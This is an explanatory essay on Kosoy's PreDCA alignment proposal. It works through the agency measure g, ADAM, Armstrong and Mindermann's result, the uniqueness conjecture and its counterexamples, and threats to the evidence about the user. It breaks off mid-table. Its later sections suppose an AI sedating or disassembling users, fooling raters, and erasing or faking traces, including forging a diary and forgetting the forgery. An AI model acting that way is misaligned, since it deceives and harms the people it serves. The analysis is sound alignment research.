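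One exposition of PreDCA mistakenly explains the probability in words as the chance that a random policy does *worse* than the agent, when it should be the chance that one does at least as well. If only one random policy in 1,024 did at least as well as Alice, her g should be 10. The reversed reading would make it about 0.001, so the most competent agents would get the lowest scores. The mistake is easy to make because Kosoy writes in terms of loss functions, where a lower number is better.

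Suppose Alice's only decisions are 20 lunches. Each day's menu has four dishes, exactly one of them vegetarian, and she always picks that one. A random policy would do the same with probability 4⁻²⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁰, so her g for the goal "eat vegetarian food" is 40. If this goal takes 15 bits to describe, its score, g − K(U), is 25. The vegetarian dish was also the cheapest on 14 of the 20 days. A random policy would pick the cheapest dish at least 14 times with probability about 2⁻¹⁵, so her g for "eat cheaply" is about 15. If that goal takes 12 bits to describe, it scores about 3, and the vegetarian goal gets about four million times as much weight as the cheap one.

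A third utility function rewards Alice for choosing item 3 on the first day, item 1 on the second, and so on through her actual choices. Her g for this function is also 40. But if the positions follow no pattern, listing them takes 2 bits a day, so specifying the function takes at least 40 bits and its score is at most 0.

Kosoy told a group planning to study these formulas that she was fairly optimistic about the definition of g. The formula for the weights was only her best guess after thinking about it briefly, and she was far from confident it was correct.

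### The goal of acting exactly like Alice

The list of lunches fails because its description grows as fast as g. A reader of the same exposition pointed out that a utility function's description can stop growing. For example, a utility function could give 1 to a policy that does exactly what a copy of Alice's brain would do, and 0 to any other policy. Once the description of this copy function includes the brain, it covers any number of decisions without getting longer.

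Suppose the brain takes 1,000 bits to describe, Alice chooses among four actions at each step, and the prior over policies is uniform, so that every sequence of actions is equally likely. Each step makes a random policy four times less likely to match her actions, which adds 2 bits to g, so the copy function scores 2n − 1,000 after n steps. A sensible goal that takes 100 bits to describe scores 0.5n − 100 if Alice pursues it imperfectly, so that each step adds only half a bit.

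| Steps | Copy function | Sensible goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −800 | −50 |
| 600 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 19,000 | 4,900 |

After 600 steps, the copy function scores higher, and its lead keeps growing. The AI would conclude that Alice wants only to behave exactly as she does, and would learn nothing about how to help her.

The counterexample needs the brain to be a finite program that generates an unlimited number of actions. Another reader thought that the absurd function would win even if the brain had no compact description, because each further action adds only one symbol to the function's program. But a symbol that picks out one of four actions takes 2 bits, and each action adds exactly 2 bits to g.

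A real brain takes far more than 1,000 bits to describe, but this hardly helps. The copy function can reward matching Alice in every situation she might face. If she could receive only two observations at each step, the first 50 steps could go in over 10¹⁵ ways. At 2 bits for each, even a brain that took 10¹⁵ bits to describe would soon be worth copying.

### A prior that favours simple policies

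The second reader also gave the standard reply, which is to replace the uniform prior over policies with a simplicity prior. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* had already suggested simplicity priors over both policies and hypotheses about the world. It defines g relative to these two priors and a loss function.

A simplicity prior assigns a weight of at least about 2⁻ᵏ to a policy that takes k bits to describe. In the example, Alice's own policy takes 1,000 bits, and it does as well as Alice by any utility function. The probability that a policy drawn from this prior does at least as well as Alice is therefore at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so her g can't exceed roughly 1,000, however many steps there are.

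Only Alice's own policy satisfies the copy function, so her g for it is close to this maximum. But the function's description has to contain her brain, so K(U) is also about 1,000, and the score is about zero. The sensible goal takes only 100 bits to describe and could score up to 900. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* intuitively describes a closely related measure as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Every bit of Alice's brain helps her act exactly like Alice, but those bits also count toward the copy function's K(U), so they don't raise its score.

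So the reply defeats the counterexample, but it also changes what g measures. With a uniform prior, a high g means that few sequences of actions do as well as Alice's, whereas with a simplicity prior it means that no short program does as well, and some short programs do very well.

### Short programs that outdo Alice

In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader objected that some highly agentic programs may get low scores because explicit optimisation is simple to describe. A program can consist of the instruction "try every plan and choose the best one by U" and a very fast-growing function that specifies an astronomical amount of computing time in a few symbols.

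This is a problem for inferring Alice's goal too. Suppose such a search takes 50 bits to describe, apart from the utility function. For the sensible goal, the whole program takes 150 bits, and with unlimited computing time it surely does at least as well as Alice. Her g for that goal is then at most about 150, and the goal scores at most 50 instead of 900. The same limit of 50 applies to every goal a search can pursue this well, because a longer description of the goal makes the program longer by the same amount. Two goals at the limit would tie even if one took 100 bits to describe and the other 300. The formula would no longer favor simple goals, and the sensible goal's lead over the copy function would depend on the length of the search procedure.

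Kosoy replied that this was an important point she was well aware of. She regards the version with unlimited computing time as a toy model. A realistic version would replace K with a measure of complexity that also accounts for the computing resources a program needs.

One common way to do this is to add a bit for every doubling of a program's running time. If the search needs 2⁴⁰⁰ operations, its total rises from 150 bits to 550, and the sensible goal can score up to 450. Alice's competence can now add to that score because her brain achieves it in real time. The same measure must apply to both utility functions and policies. If the prior over policies included the running time of Alice's brain and K(U) didn't, the copy function would gain the difference.

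The reply to the copy function therefore depends on a second repair. Kosoy expects the realistic measure to use what she calls a frugal universal prior, which would be rich enough to describe the real world but contain only hypotheses that a feasible algorithm can plan with. Finding such a prior is an open problem on her agenda.

### Quantities that no program can compute

A newcomer asked how a physical computer could run PreDCA, since K(U) is uncomputable. An AI can find a description of a utility function and later find a shorter one, but in general it can't prove that no shorter one exists. Its estimates of K(U) can therefore be too high, but not too low.

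Errors of this kind could make the AI strongly favor the wrong goal. Suppose the shortest description it has found for Alice's real goal is 140 bits long, while a rival goal with the same g has a 120-bit description. The AI gives the rival about a million times as much weight as the real goal. If the real goal also has an undiscovered 100-bit description, it should get about a million times as much weight as the rival.

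The newcomer was told that the AI would make increasingly well-informed guesses using something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* criticises logical induction because it takes no account of the computing resources required, and because its guarantees concern only the infinitely long run, without useful bounds on how quickly the guesses improve. The AI may therefore act on the wrong goals before it learns to weigh Alice's goals correctly.

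Limiting the computing time helps here too. If a description counts only when its program finishes within a set time, the AI could in principle find the shortest one by trying them all, although this would take far too long in practice.

The definition of g also requires the AI to decide whether a random policy does *at least* as well as Alice's, and no algorithm can always decide this exactly, even when it can compute both values to any desired precision. In a discussion under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy said she didn't necessarily consider this a defect, because the AI can still compare the values within any chosen margin of error. For behaviour that repeats in a cycle, requiring the utility function to be defined by a finite-state machine would allow exact comparisons. The version with limited computing power needs this restriction anyway.

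These replies adequately answer the claim that an uncomputable definition is useless, since computable approximations exist. It is harder to say how good an approximation must be before an AI can safely act on it. The example above suggests that an error of a few dozen bits could be too much.

### The choice of language

K(U) also depends on the programming language, though changing the language alters it by at most a fixed number of bits. Kosoy considers this limit important, and criticises Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier measure of intelligence for lacking a comparable one.

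The limit may still be larger than the differences between goals. Suppose Alice always takes the desk furthest from her colleagues. In one language, "wants quiet" takes 80 bits and "wants to be alone" takes 90. Another language might have a short command for counting people and none for measuring sound, so that "wants quiet" takes 95 bits and "wants to be alone" takes 85. If both goals explain her policy equally well, the first language gives quiet about 1,000 times as much weight as solitude, and the second does the reverse.

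A badly chosen language could also bring back the copy function. For example, a language might have a built-in 5-bit command that runs Alice's brain. If the AI used this language to measure utility functions but an ordinary one to measure policies, the copy function would have a g of 1,000 and a K of 5, for a score of 995. If the AI used the special language for both, g and K would both be about 5, and the copy function would again score zero. But Alice's policy would now be so simple that her g couldn't exceed 5 for any goal. The sensible goal would score −95, and the AI would see hardly any sign that she wanted anything.

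Nobody would choose such a language on purpose, but the example shows that the designers need one language for policies and utility functions that can express human goals much more briefly than a whole human being. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* accepts that the choice of language will matter for some objects, since there is "no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock". Kosoy expects the inferred function to be more stable for strongly agentic policies, but that doesn't settle whether it would be unique.

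### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

A more general objection predates PreDCA. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer what a person wants from their behaviour, even with a perfect description of that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

An explanation of behaviour can be split into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and limitations. Suppose Alice buys a lottery ticket every week. She may want money and misjudge the odds, or she may know the odds and enjoy the draw. She may also dislike everything about lotteries and have a planner that always makes her do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing and buy the tickets out of habit. All four explanations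 predict the same policy. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, given the right planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why we can't expect the absurd explanations to be more complicated than the true one. Any complete explanation of Alice must contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's own 1,000 bits. The explanation "she perfectly pursues the goal of acting exactly like this" needs only a few bits more than that. So do "she wants nothing and acts like this anyway" and the explanation with everything reversed. These degenerate explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it must also specify which of Alice's actions were mistakes, and the policy alone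 doesn't contain that information. An AI that accepted a degenerate explanation could serve Alice almost as badly as possible.

Kosoy reports their conclusion as a claim that purely behavioural evidence essentially can't support any assignment of a utility function, and says that she argues the opposite. Her answer in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is that the contrived function that rewards exactly one policy typically fails her criterion, because its complexity cancels its g. The same criterion removes the other degenerate explanations. With invented numbers for a policy of 1,000 bits, and with computing time limited so that a brute-force search doesn't cap the scores, the comparison looks like this:

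| Explanation of Alice's policy | g | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pursues a real goal, imperfectly | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| She perfectly pursues acting exactly like Alice | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 0 |
| She wants nothing | 0 | A few bits | Just below 0 |
| She wants the opposite of the real goal | About 0 | About 100 | About −100 |

If Alice wants nothing, every policy is as good as hers, so her g is zero. If she wants the opposite of what she achieves, nearly every random policy serves her better than her own, so her g is close to zero.

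Armstrong and Mindermann look for the shortest explanation of everything Alice does, while Kosoy looks for a short goal that Alice pursues unusually well. Kosoy's formula relies on the assumption that people tend to be good at getting what they want. It doesn't have to account for the rest of the policy, so it doesn't require comparing complete planners.

That assumption is reasonable, but it isn't a fact about Alice's policy, so no observation of what she does could confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that simplicity has to be supplemented by assumptions of this kind, which they called normative. Kosoy's formula is therefore better understood as supplying the missing assumption than as refuting their theorem. Where the assumption is wrong, as it may be when people repeatedly make the same mistake, the formula will tend to treat the mistake as a goal.

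### The computations a person runs

Another reason Kosoy resists the word "behavioural" is that an agent's policy includes the computations it chooses to run. She has written that the policy therefore in a sense reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts". *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* likewise says that the proposal's assumptions are much weaker than they seem because "policy" covers more than outward behaviour.

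A person's policy gives the AI more evidence about their values than their actions alone. Two people might buy the same lottery tickets every week. One multiplies the prize by the odds each time and makes the same error, while the other never calculates anything and spends the evening imagining the draw. An observer who saw only the purchases couldn't tell them apart. In Kosoy's theory they have different policies, and the calculation would be evidence that the first person wants the money.

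Inferring a utility function from a policy that lists a person's thoughts still requires the assumption about competence, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to any policy. Somebody who wanted to lose money and had a perverse planner might do the same faulty multiplication.

To say that Alice's brain is multiplying two numbers, the AI needs a rule that translates between events in the brain and computations. With a sufficiently contrived rule, almost any pattern of nerve signals could count as almost any calculation. Kosoy has suggested that the definition of g may need a penalty for the complexity of this rule, like the penalty K(U) for complicated goals. Such a penalty would make the result depend on the choice of language in one more place. Kosoy also noted that the amount of computing power the rule attributes to an agent would become a separate measure of its intelligence.

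### The decision rule attributed to the person

A commenter in a discussion of infra-Bayesian theory raised a different difficulty. The utility function that leads an agent to a given policy depends on how the agent makes decisions. If the theory models somebody as a worst-case reasoner when they aren't one, it can reproduce their choices only with a utility function that looks strange to people.

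Suppose Alice has to write a report and believes only that the probability of a power cut is between 0.2 and 0.6. On the computer, she will finish the whole report if the power stays on and lose everything if it fails. On paper, she is certain to finish half. She finds the two plans equally good. Let a whole report be worth 1 to her and no report be worth 0. How much is half a report worth?

| Rule attributed to Alice | Probability of a power cut she plans for | Inferred value of half a report |
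|---|---|---|
| Expected value, using the middle of the range | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Worst case | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Now the AI can offer her either half a report for certain or a fair coin toss for a whole one. The coin toss is worth 0.5 by either rule, since its odds are known. The AI chooses the certain half if it has inferred that half a report is worth 0.6, and the coin toss if it has inferred 0.4. Given Alice's original decision and information, the AI would reproduce her choice either way, because the errors in the inferred value and the rule would cancel. They no longer cancel when the AI knows more than she did, which is when she most needs its help.

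Both inferred functions rank the whole report above half of it, and half above nothing. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked whether utility functions related in roughly this way should count as equivalent. Kosoy said no, because stretching the scale unevenly changes the expected values of uncertain outcomes.

The commenter was mainly worried about proposals in which people check what the AI has learned. PreDCA has no such feedback, but Kosoy relies on tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning. If someone used these tools and found that the AI had assigned Alice a utility of 0.4 for half a report, they would need to know which decision rule it had attributed to her to judge whether this was a mistake.

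Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that one can rewrite worst-case reasoning as ordinary expected utility in a game against an imaginary opponent, "Murphy", who picks the most harmful of the permitted probabilities. This shows that the two rules belong to one mathematical theory, but not whether Alice plans as if Murphy were there.

The AI could tell from Alice's policy which rule she follows. Both rules agree when the odds are known, so her choices about coin tosses and dice determine how much half a report is worth to her. If she treats half a report as equal to a 60 per cent chance of a whole one, its value is 0.6, and her indifference about the power cut shows that she plans for a probability of 0.4. If its value is 0.4, she plans for the worst. The AI has access to these choices even if Alice has never faced them, because her policy includes them.

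The theory can express both results as beliefs. If a set of probability distributions has only one member, Murphy has nothing to choose, so worst-case reasoning is the same as maximising expected value. In the optional refinement of the 2023 version, the AI already infers the user's prior as well as the utility function. If that prior may be a set of distributions, the AI can infer how cautious Alice is from the size of the set, though this makes the description longer. This wouldn't cover somebody who is optimistic about unknown odds and plans for the best case, as some gamblers do. The AI would have to describe such a person with a rule from outside the theory, or explain the optimism as a preference for gambling itself.

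## Whether a policy determines a single utility function

Several utility functions may tie for the highest weight, however good the formula is. The tie is harmless if they always lead to the same actions, but they may all fit everything Alice does and still imply different actions for an AI that knows more and acts on her behalf. Kosoy conjectured that for an ideal agent the tied functions would be nearly the same. She conceded that this was false as stated after a reader commented on it, and another reader then found a counterexample to some of her revised versions.

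### ADAM and the conjecture

The conjecture is in Direction 17.5 of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, where Kosoy measures agency with ADAM, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. The measure g depends on how likely a random policy is to do as well as Alice's. ADAM depends instead on how long a program has to be to do as well. When the AI already knows an agent's prior beliefs, the score of a policy π is

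g₀(π) = sup_U [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

Here π′ ranges over the policies that achieve at least as much expected utility as π under U, K is description length as before, and sup_U is the highest value over all computable utility functions. Suppose a goal takes 100 bits to describe, and the shortest program that serves it as well as Alice does takes 700 bits. That goal gives her a score of 600, and the AI would attribute it to her if no other goal gave her a higher score. In the full version of ADAM, the AI looks for the best combination of a utility function and a prior, and subtracts the complexity of both.

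A program always does as well as itself, so its score can't exceed its length by more than a constant. Only a policy that no program can compute has an infinite score. One such policy is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts from the Solomonoff prior and always takes the action with the highest expected utility, with no limit on computation. Kosoy simplified the problem by starting with this extreme case.

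She conjectures that if a policy π* is the AIXI policy for two computable utility functions U₁ and U₂, then U₁ and U₂ are locally equivalent. Both functions assign a number from 0 to 1 to every infinite history of observations and actions. They are locally equivalent if every infinite history has a neighbourhood in which U₁ = αU₂ + β, for some constants α > 0 and β. A neighbourhood of a history contains all the histories that agree with it up to some step.

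If α and β were the same everywhere, the two functions would differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and would always lead to the same choices. Kosoy let the constants vary between neighbourhoods because small changes to rewards that occur a limited number of times may not affect the optimal policy. This makes the conjecture weaker than it may look. Suppose Alice's first observation is a letter saying whether her office will move to the city or the coast. Even if the conjecture were true, the AI might learn how she ranks the possible lives within each place but not which move she would prefer, because she had no say in the move and her choices needn't reveal that preference. An AI that could affect which letter she gets would need to know which move she prefers.

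### Values after an action Alice never takes

In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, Frank_R, a reader of the agenda, asked whether one could slightly change a utility function at a place far from anything the optimal policy does, without changing that policy. In Frank_R's example of an AI that plays Go, the winning strategy should stay the same if some weird board position were worth −1.01 instead of −1.

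Kosoy called this a good catch, said that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", and gave a simpler counterexample. Suppose Alice's policy is optimal for U₁ and never leads her to resign from her job. Let U₂ equal U₁ on every history in which she doesn't resign and 0 on every history in which she does. Her policy has the same expected utility under both functions. No policy has higher expected utility under U₂ than under U₁, because U₁ is never negative, so her policy is optimal for U₂ as well. But the two functions aren't locally equivalent. After a resignation, αU₂ + β is constant, while U₁ may still be higher for a happy retirement than for a miserable one.

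An AI that settled on U₂ would never help Alice to resign, even if it had found her a much better job.

Kosoy listed four possible repairs:

1. Let utility depend only on the agent's observations and not on its actions.
2. Use instrumental reward functions. Roughly, these depend on what could happen from now on under each course of action, and not on how the agent got there.
3. Compare U₁ and U₂ only on histories that the policy itself can produce.
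4. Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

She had doubts about two of these. Comparing the functions only on the policy's own histories might not be enough for superimitation, because in the example the AI may need to consider a resignation that Alice never would. She was also unsure how to extend the requirement of optimality after untaken actions to agents with finite scores.

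That requirement suits PreDCA in one respect, because Alice's program determines what she would do after resigning, however unlikely she is to resign. As worded, though, it doesn't exclude Kosoy's counterexample. If every life after a resignation has utility 0, all of Alice's responses are equally good, so whatever she would do is optimal. To exclude the counterexample, the requirement would have to be that her response is the only optimal one.

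### A rescaling that leaves the policy unchanged

Frank_R also asked about stretching the utility scale. If f is an increasing function such as f(x) = x², then U₁ and f(U₁) have the same best outcomes, so they might seem to have the same optimal policy.

Kosoy explains, in a reply about uncertain outcomes, why a utility function and its square need not have the same optimal policy. Suppose Alice can have an outcome worth 0.6 for certain, or toss a coin between outcomes worth 1 and 0.1. The coin toss has an expected value of 0.55, so she should take the certain outcome. If the utilities are squared, the certain outcome is worth 0.36 and the coin toss 0.505, so she should toss the coin. The two functions have different optimal policies, and the conjecture does not cover such a pair.

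But an agent may never face a choice on which the two scales disagree. The second counterexample, from another reader, is such a case, although the reader didn't describe it as a rescaling.

Suppose an agent sees a green or a red light, presses a left or a right button, sees another light, and so on forever. All that matters is n, the number of green lights before the first red one. The two utility functions are

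U₁ = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and U₂ = 1 − 3⁻ⁿ

and both equal 1 if the light stays green forever. U₂ is an increasing function of U₁, since a longer green run is better by both.

The agent's prior gives probability 3/4 to one simple environment, in which the first light is green and after that the left button always gives green and the right button always gives red. The remaining 1/4 is distributed according to an ordinary Solomonoff prior. One can design a programming language whose Solomonoff prior has this form, and the conjecture doesn't exclude such languages.

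Suppose the agent has pressed left every time and seen n green lights. If it presses left again, it gets another green light with probability at least 3/4, and its utility by U₁ is then at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ below the maximum. Otherwise it is at most 2⁻ⁿ below. The expected shortfall is therefore at most 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/8 of 2⁻ⁿ. If it presses right, the run ends with probability at least 3/4 and the shortfall is 2⁻ⁿ. Even if everything goes perfectly in the remaining cases, the expected shortfall is at least 3/4 of 2⁻ⁿ. The same calculation for U₂ gives:

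| Utility function | Expected shortfall after pressing left | After pressing right |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ | At most 5/8 × 2⁻ⁿ | At least 3/4 × 2⁻ⁿ |
| U₂ | At most 1/2 × 3⁻ⁿ | At least 3/4 × 3⁻ⁿ |

Pressing left is better under both utility functions, whatever n is. Each green light also fits the simple environment, so the probability of that environment never falls below 3/4 as long as the lights stay green. After the first red light, nothing the agent does matters. "Always press left" is therefore optimal for both functions. Any probability above 2/3 would work in place of 3/4.

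The functions aren't locally equivalent at the history in which every light is green. If they were, U₁ would equal αU₂ + β near that history for some fixed α and β. Both functions equal 1 when every light is green, so α + β = 1. If the run ends after n green lights, U₁ is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and αU₂ + β is 1 − α × 3⁻ⁿ. These are equal only if α = (3/2)ⁿ, which is 1.5 for n = 1 and about 58 for n = 10. Every neighbourhood of the all-green history contains runs of many different lengths, so no single α fits.

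The difference would matter to an AI that could offer the agent a choice between a guaranteed run of one green light and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance that the light stays green forever and a 40 per cent chance that it is red from the start. The gamble is worth 0.6 under both utility functions, but the guaranteed run is worth 0.5 under U₁ and about 0.67 under U₂. The AI couldn't tell from the agent's policy which option the agent would prefer.

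### What is left of the repairs

The first repair on Kosoy's list fails in the lights example because both functions depend only on observations. Comparing the functions only on histories that the policy can produce also fails, because an agent that always presses left still assigns some probability to a red light after any number of green ones, and those are the histories where the two functions conflict.

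The example doesn't apply to instrumental reward functions. U₁ and U₂ depend on whether the green run is still intact, but an instrumental reward couldn't depend on this in the simple environment, because the same things can happen next regardless of what has happened before.

The example may also fail to rule out requiring that a policy be optimal even after actions it would not take. Suppose the agent has pressed right and seen a green light. This rules out the simple environment, leaving only the remaining quarter of the agent's prior, so the calculation no longer shows that left is the best choice. Nobody has settled whether the same action would still be optimal under both utility functions in that case.

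The second reader pointed out that "always press left" is a very short program, so its ADAM score is low, but Kosoy was interested in policies with an infinite score. The reader suspected that the conjecture would still fail if restricted to such policies, but found it hard to give a concrete example with an uncomputable policy.

One can apparently construct such an example by joining two tasks, although nobody did so in the comments. If the first light is green, the agent's utility is the same as before. If it is red, utility depends on how well the agent guesses each later light, pressing left for green and right for red, with later guesses counting for less. No program is optimal at guessing, because for every program there is a computable sequence of lights on which all its guesses are wrong, and an ideal agent would learn that sequence. The optimal policy for the joint task is therefore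 uncomputable, and its score is infinite. The utility functions built from 2⁻ⁿ and 3⁻ⁿ still share this policy but aren't locally equivalent.

Alice's values may be less ambiguous than those of the agent with the lights. That agent sees only green until the run ends, so it never gets evidence of a gamble with known odds. Alice's policy includes her responses to dice, insurance and lotteries, which could show how she values uncertain outcomes. A better conjecture might require a prior under which such choices come up often enough, but it would have to specify how often and for which outcomes. In a note beside the original conjecture, Kosoy says only that other versions might be true.

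### Near-perfect planners with low scores

Kosoy hopes to recover a utility function, but this depends on the agent having a high score. An agent can apparently pursue a goal almost perfectly and still have a low score. The reader who objected that short search programs limit Alice's score made the same argument about the search program itself.

Suppose a planner searches for the best policy according to some utility function U. Its description needs C bits for the general search procedure, K(U) bits for the goal, and a few bits for the amount of effort. A few bits are enough because the program can set its effort to A(k, k), where A is the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function, using only about log k bits. When k is 4, this takes 2 bits, and A(4, 4) has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

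Suppose C is 50 and the goal takes 1,000 bits, so the whole planner takes 1,052. To find its score, the AI tries different utility functions as explanations of what the planner does:

- If the explanation takes 950 bits or more, the planner's own length limits the score to 1,052 − 950 = 102.
- If the explanation is shorter, say 300 bits, one can give the same search procedure that shorter goal. The new planner takes 352 bits and presumably serves the 300-bit goal at least as well as the original planner does, so the score is at most 52.

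The planner's score is therefore at most 102 (2C + log k in general), even if its goal takes a million bits to describe. AIXI with the same goal could have an infinite score, although the planner may behave almost exactly like AIXI.

The reader said this argument wasn't a proof. It assumes that a planner aimed at the shorter goal serves that goal at least as well as a planner aimed at something else. There could be exceptions, but the reader thought that they would be strange, and that it would be disappointing if ADAM worked only because of them.

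Kosoy replies that a realistic measure has to count computing time, which answers this argument. If every doubling of the running time adds one bit, a planner with an effort of A(4, 4) no longer counts as a short program. A planner that uses 2¹⁰⁰ operations could score up to about 200, since the 100 extra bits now count in its favour. More powerful planners could then score higher, as one would expect of a measure of agency.

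The reply also means that the uniqueness conjecture is about the wrong limit, because AIXI is the ideal agent only when computing time is ignored. If the measure counts computing time, someone would have to identify the best possible agents and then ask whether their policies determine their goals. In her later review of progress, Kosoy mentioned an article by Ali Cataltepe on "string machines", which she considers a rather elegant way to account for computing time. She listed no new results on ADAM itself.

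### When the AI has to infer beliefs too

The conjecture assumes that the AI knows the agent's prior. Kosoy notes that if the AI has to infer the prior and the utility function together, some changes to both leave the agent's decision problem the same.

Suppose Alice takes an umbrella to work. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Probability of rain | Gain from the umbrella if it rains | Cost if it stays dry |
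|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.2 | 10 | 1 |
| Explanation B | 0.5 | 4 | 1.6 |

Under both explanations, the umbrella has an expected gain of 2 and an expected loss of 0.8. Kosoy therefore suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility.

The product is enough to determine the AI's choice if the AI starts from Alice's beliefs and then updates on what it sees. Suppose the AI sees a barometer reading that is four times as likely on dry days as on rainy ones. The comparison becomes 2 against 3.2 under either explanation, so the AI leaves the umbrella at home. But if the AI uses its own forecast instead of Alice's beliefs, the explanations can lead to different choices. If it forecasts a 0.2 probability of rain, the umbrella is worth taking under explanation A (2 against 0.8) but not under explanation B (0.8 against 1.28).

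The simplest 2023 version of PreDCA uses the AI's own prior, so it would have to separate Alice's beliefs from her values. The refinement that also infers her prior could avoid this if it kept her beliefs and values together.

### The theorems Kosoy wanted first

A group of researchers proposed to work on PreDCA and test the theory's definition of an agent. Kosoy told them the project seemed extremely ambitious, and that if they meant real-world demonstrations, it would take many people many years. She advised them to choose one first step and begin with the standard kind of agent, because the physicalist theory would build on that.

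She wanted theorems of two kinds:

1. For an agent with a very high g, the AI can infer the long-run behaviour of the utility function almost unambiguously.
2. If one agent infers another's utility function and then optimises it, with an advantage such as richer observations, the second agent does better in the long run than it could on its own.

The first theorem is close to the uniqueness conjecture, but it concerns agents that are very good rather than perfect, and it allows a little ambiguity. The counterexample with the lights matters for this theorem too, because its two utility functions differ in the long run. Any proof would need an assumption that excludes such cases.

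The second is closer to what PreDCA has to do. Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that even a complete answer to Direction 17.5 wouldn't be enough. The AI can presumably infer an agent's utility function almost perfectly only when the agent's score is very high, but such an agent is already close to optimal and hardly needs help. An agent with a lower score has more room for improvement, but errors in the inferred function might cancel the benefit. The AI therefore needs some advantage over the person it serves.

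The simplest advantage the AI could have over the person is extra sensors, like the barometer in the umbrella example. Kosoy finds this somewhat disappointing, because she wants the AI to be better at thinking and not only better informed. She prefers a model in which better hardware lets the AI run computations faster than the person, or run some that the person can't run at all. No one has yet proved for either model that the advantage outweighs the errors.

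Kosoy also warned the group that, because of the risks, it should not build practical implementations that could compete with neural networks until the theory is much further along. The group answered that it only meant to run tests in a toy setting, might try to prove some of the bounds, and would avoid competitive implementations. It then asked to continue the discussion in private. As of October 2026, the group doesn't appear to have published any results, and neither theorem appears to have a published proof.

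## Changing the user or the evidence about the user

Even if Alice's policy determines a single utility function, the AI has to infer it from the right version of Alice. A powerful AI could change her after it starts running, and so could other people. Anyone who wants to redirect the AI could also tamper with its evidence about her.

### Values from before the start

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, argued in a forum exchange that nothing an AI can sense would settle what humans want, because the AI could fool or disassemble the people who rate it. Kosoy agreed that this was tricky but thought it was probably tractable. She replied that PreDCA takes people's values from the programs that were running before the AI started, and disassembling people afterward doesn't change which programs those were.

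Leake's exposition of the 2022 talk, *PreDCA*, describes the user as an "instant-agent" that exists just before the AI does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) instead puts the cut-off at the point when the AI begins to influence the user. The difference is small if the user first reads the AI's output just after launch, but it can matter if the AI is tested earlier. Suppose Bob tests the system on Monday, the day before launch, and Alice reads a transcript that evening and adopts some of the AI's opinions. A cut-off at launch would include those opinions among her values, while a cut-off at the first influence would exclude them. Kosoy doesn't discuss test runs, but her 2023 wording seems to handle this case better.

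The cut-off removes one reason for changing Alice, but the AI might have others. For example, sedating her could make some plan easier to carry out. The Alice of 9:00 would presumably have minded this very much, so an accurately inferred utility function would give the AI a strong reason not to sedate her. If the AI failed to infer that preference, the cut-off wouldn't protect her.

### Erased and faked traces

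A reader of Soto's summary pointed out that the AI can't observe the past directly. It has to infer what Alice did from the traces that remain, such as a photograph or the things she bought for her house. The reader saw two ways to attack this inference, by erasing the traces or by faking them.

Soto replied that the AI models the whole world, including its history, and then checks what the user did in that history, rather than looking for traces of one person. Everything in the physical world affects many other things, so erasing or faking evidence also leaves traces. For instance, burning Alice's diary leaves ash and a gap on the shelf. Soto expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out what had really happened.

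The reader asked whether enough traces would survive and whether anyone could put bounds on how many would, since blowing up many things at once might destroy more than the AI could recover from elsewhere. Another reader was less worried, because the AI only has to understand a person's preferences, and anyone with a large digital footprint has probably left enough evidence for that.

Soto's default answer was that an AI that fails to reconstruct the past lacks capability, and less capable systems are less dangerous. People could easily turn off an AI that couldn't form a moderately accurate model of the world. But he conceded that if physics makes it impossible to reconstruct the past efficiently, PreDCA might be slightly more dangerous for extremely capable systems.

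This concession may matter more than he suggested, because an AI can be ignorant of Alice's past and still act effectively in the present. If a fire killed Alice and destroyed her home an hour after the launch, the AI would know less about her, but just as much about chemistry, finance and the local power grid. Some of the lost information would have left the Earth as light, which nothing can overtake. Nobody appears to have published the bounds the reader asked for.

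The best evidence about the earlier Alice is usually the living Alice. An hour after the launch, her brain still runs nearly the same program as before. Altering her wouldn't change the values the AI is trying to satisfy, but it would damage the best evidence of what those values are. The AI therefore has a reason to keep her as she is, at least until it has learned what it needs.

Faking evidence is probably more dangerous than erasing it. If somebody erases the evidence, the AI remains uncertain between several hypotheses about what Alice wanted, and it looks for a plan that does well across them. Faked evidence can make the AI confident in a wrong hypothesis.

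### Whether the AI would mislead itself

An AI would normally gain nothing by coming to believe that Alice wanted something easy, even though this might make its task easier. None of the published comments on PreDCA works through such a case, but a small calculation shows why.

Suppose the AI thinks Alice wanted a quiet office with probability 0.4 and a lively one with probability 0.6. A quiet office is easy to arrange, so the plan for one is worth 1 if she wanted quiet. The plan for a lively office is worth only 0.5 if she wanted that. Either plan is worth 0 if she wanted the other kind. Her diary would settle the question, and the AI can read it, burn it, or forge an entry in favour of quiet and arrange to forget the forgery.

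| What the AI does with the diary | Expected value by its present beliefs | Value it will later believe it has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it | 0.7 | 1 or 0.5 (0.7 on average) |
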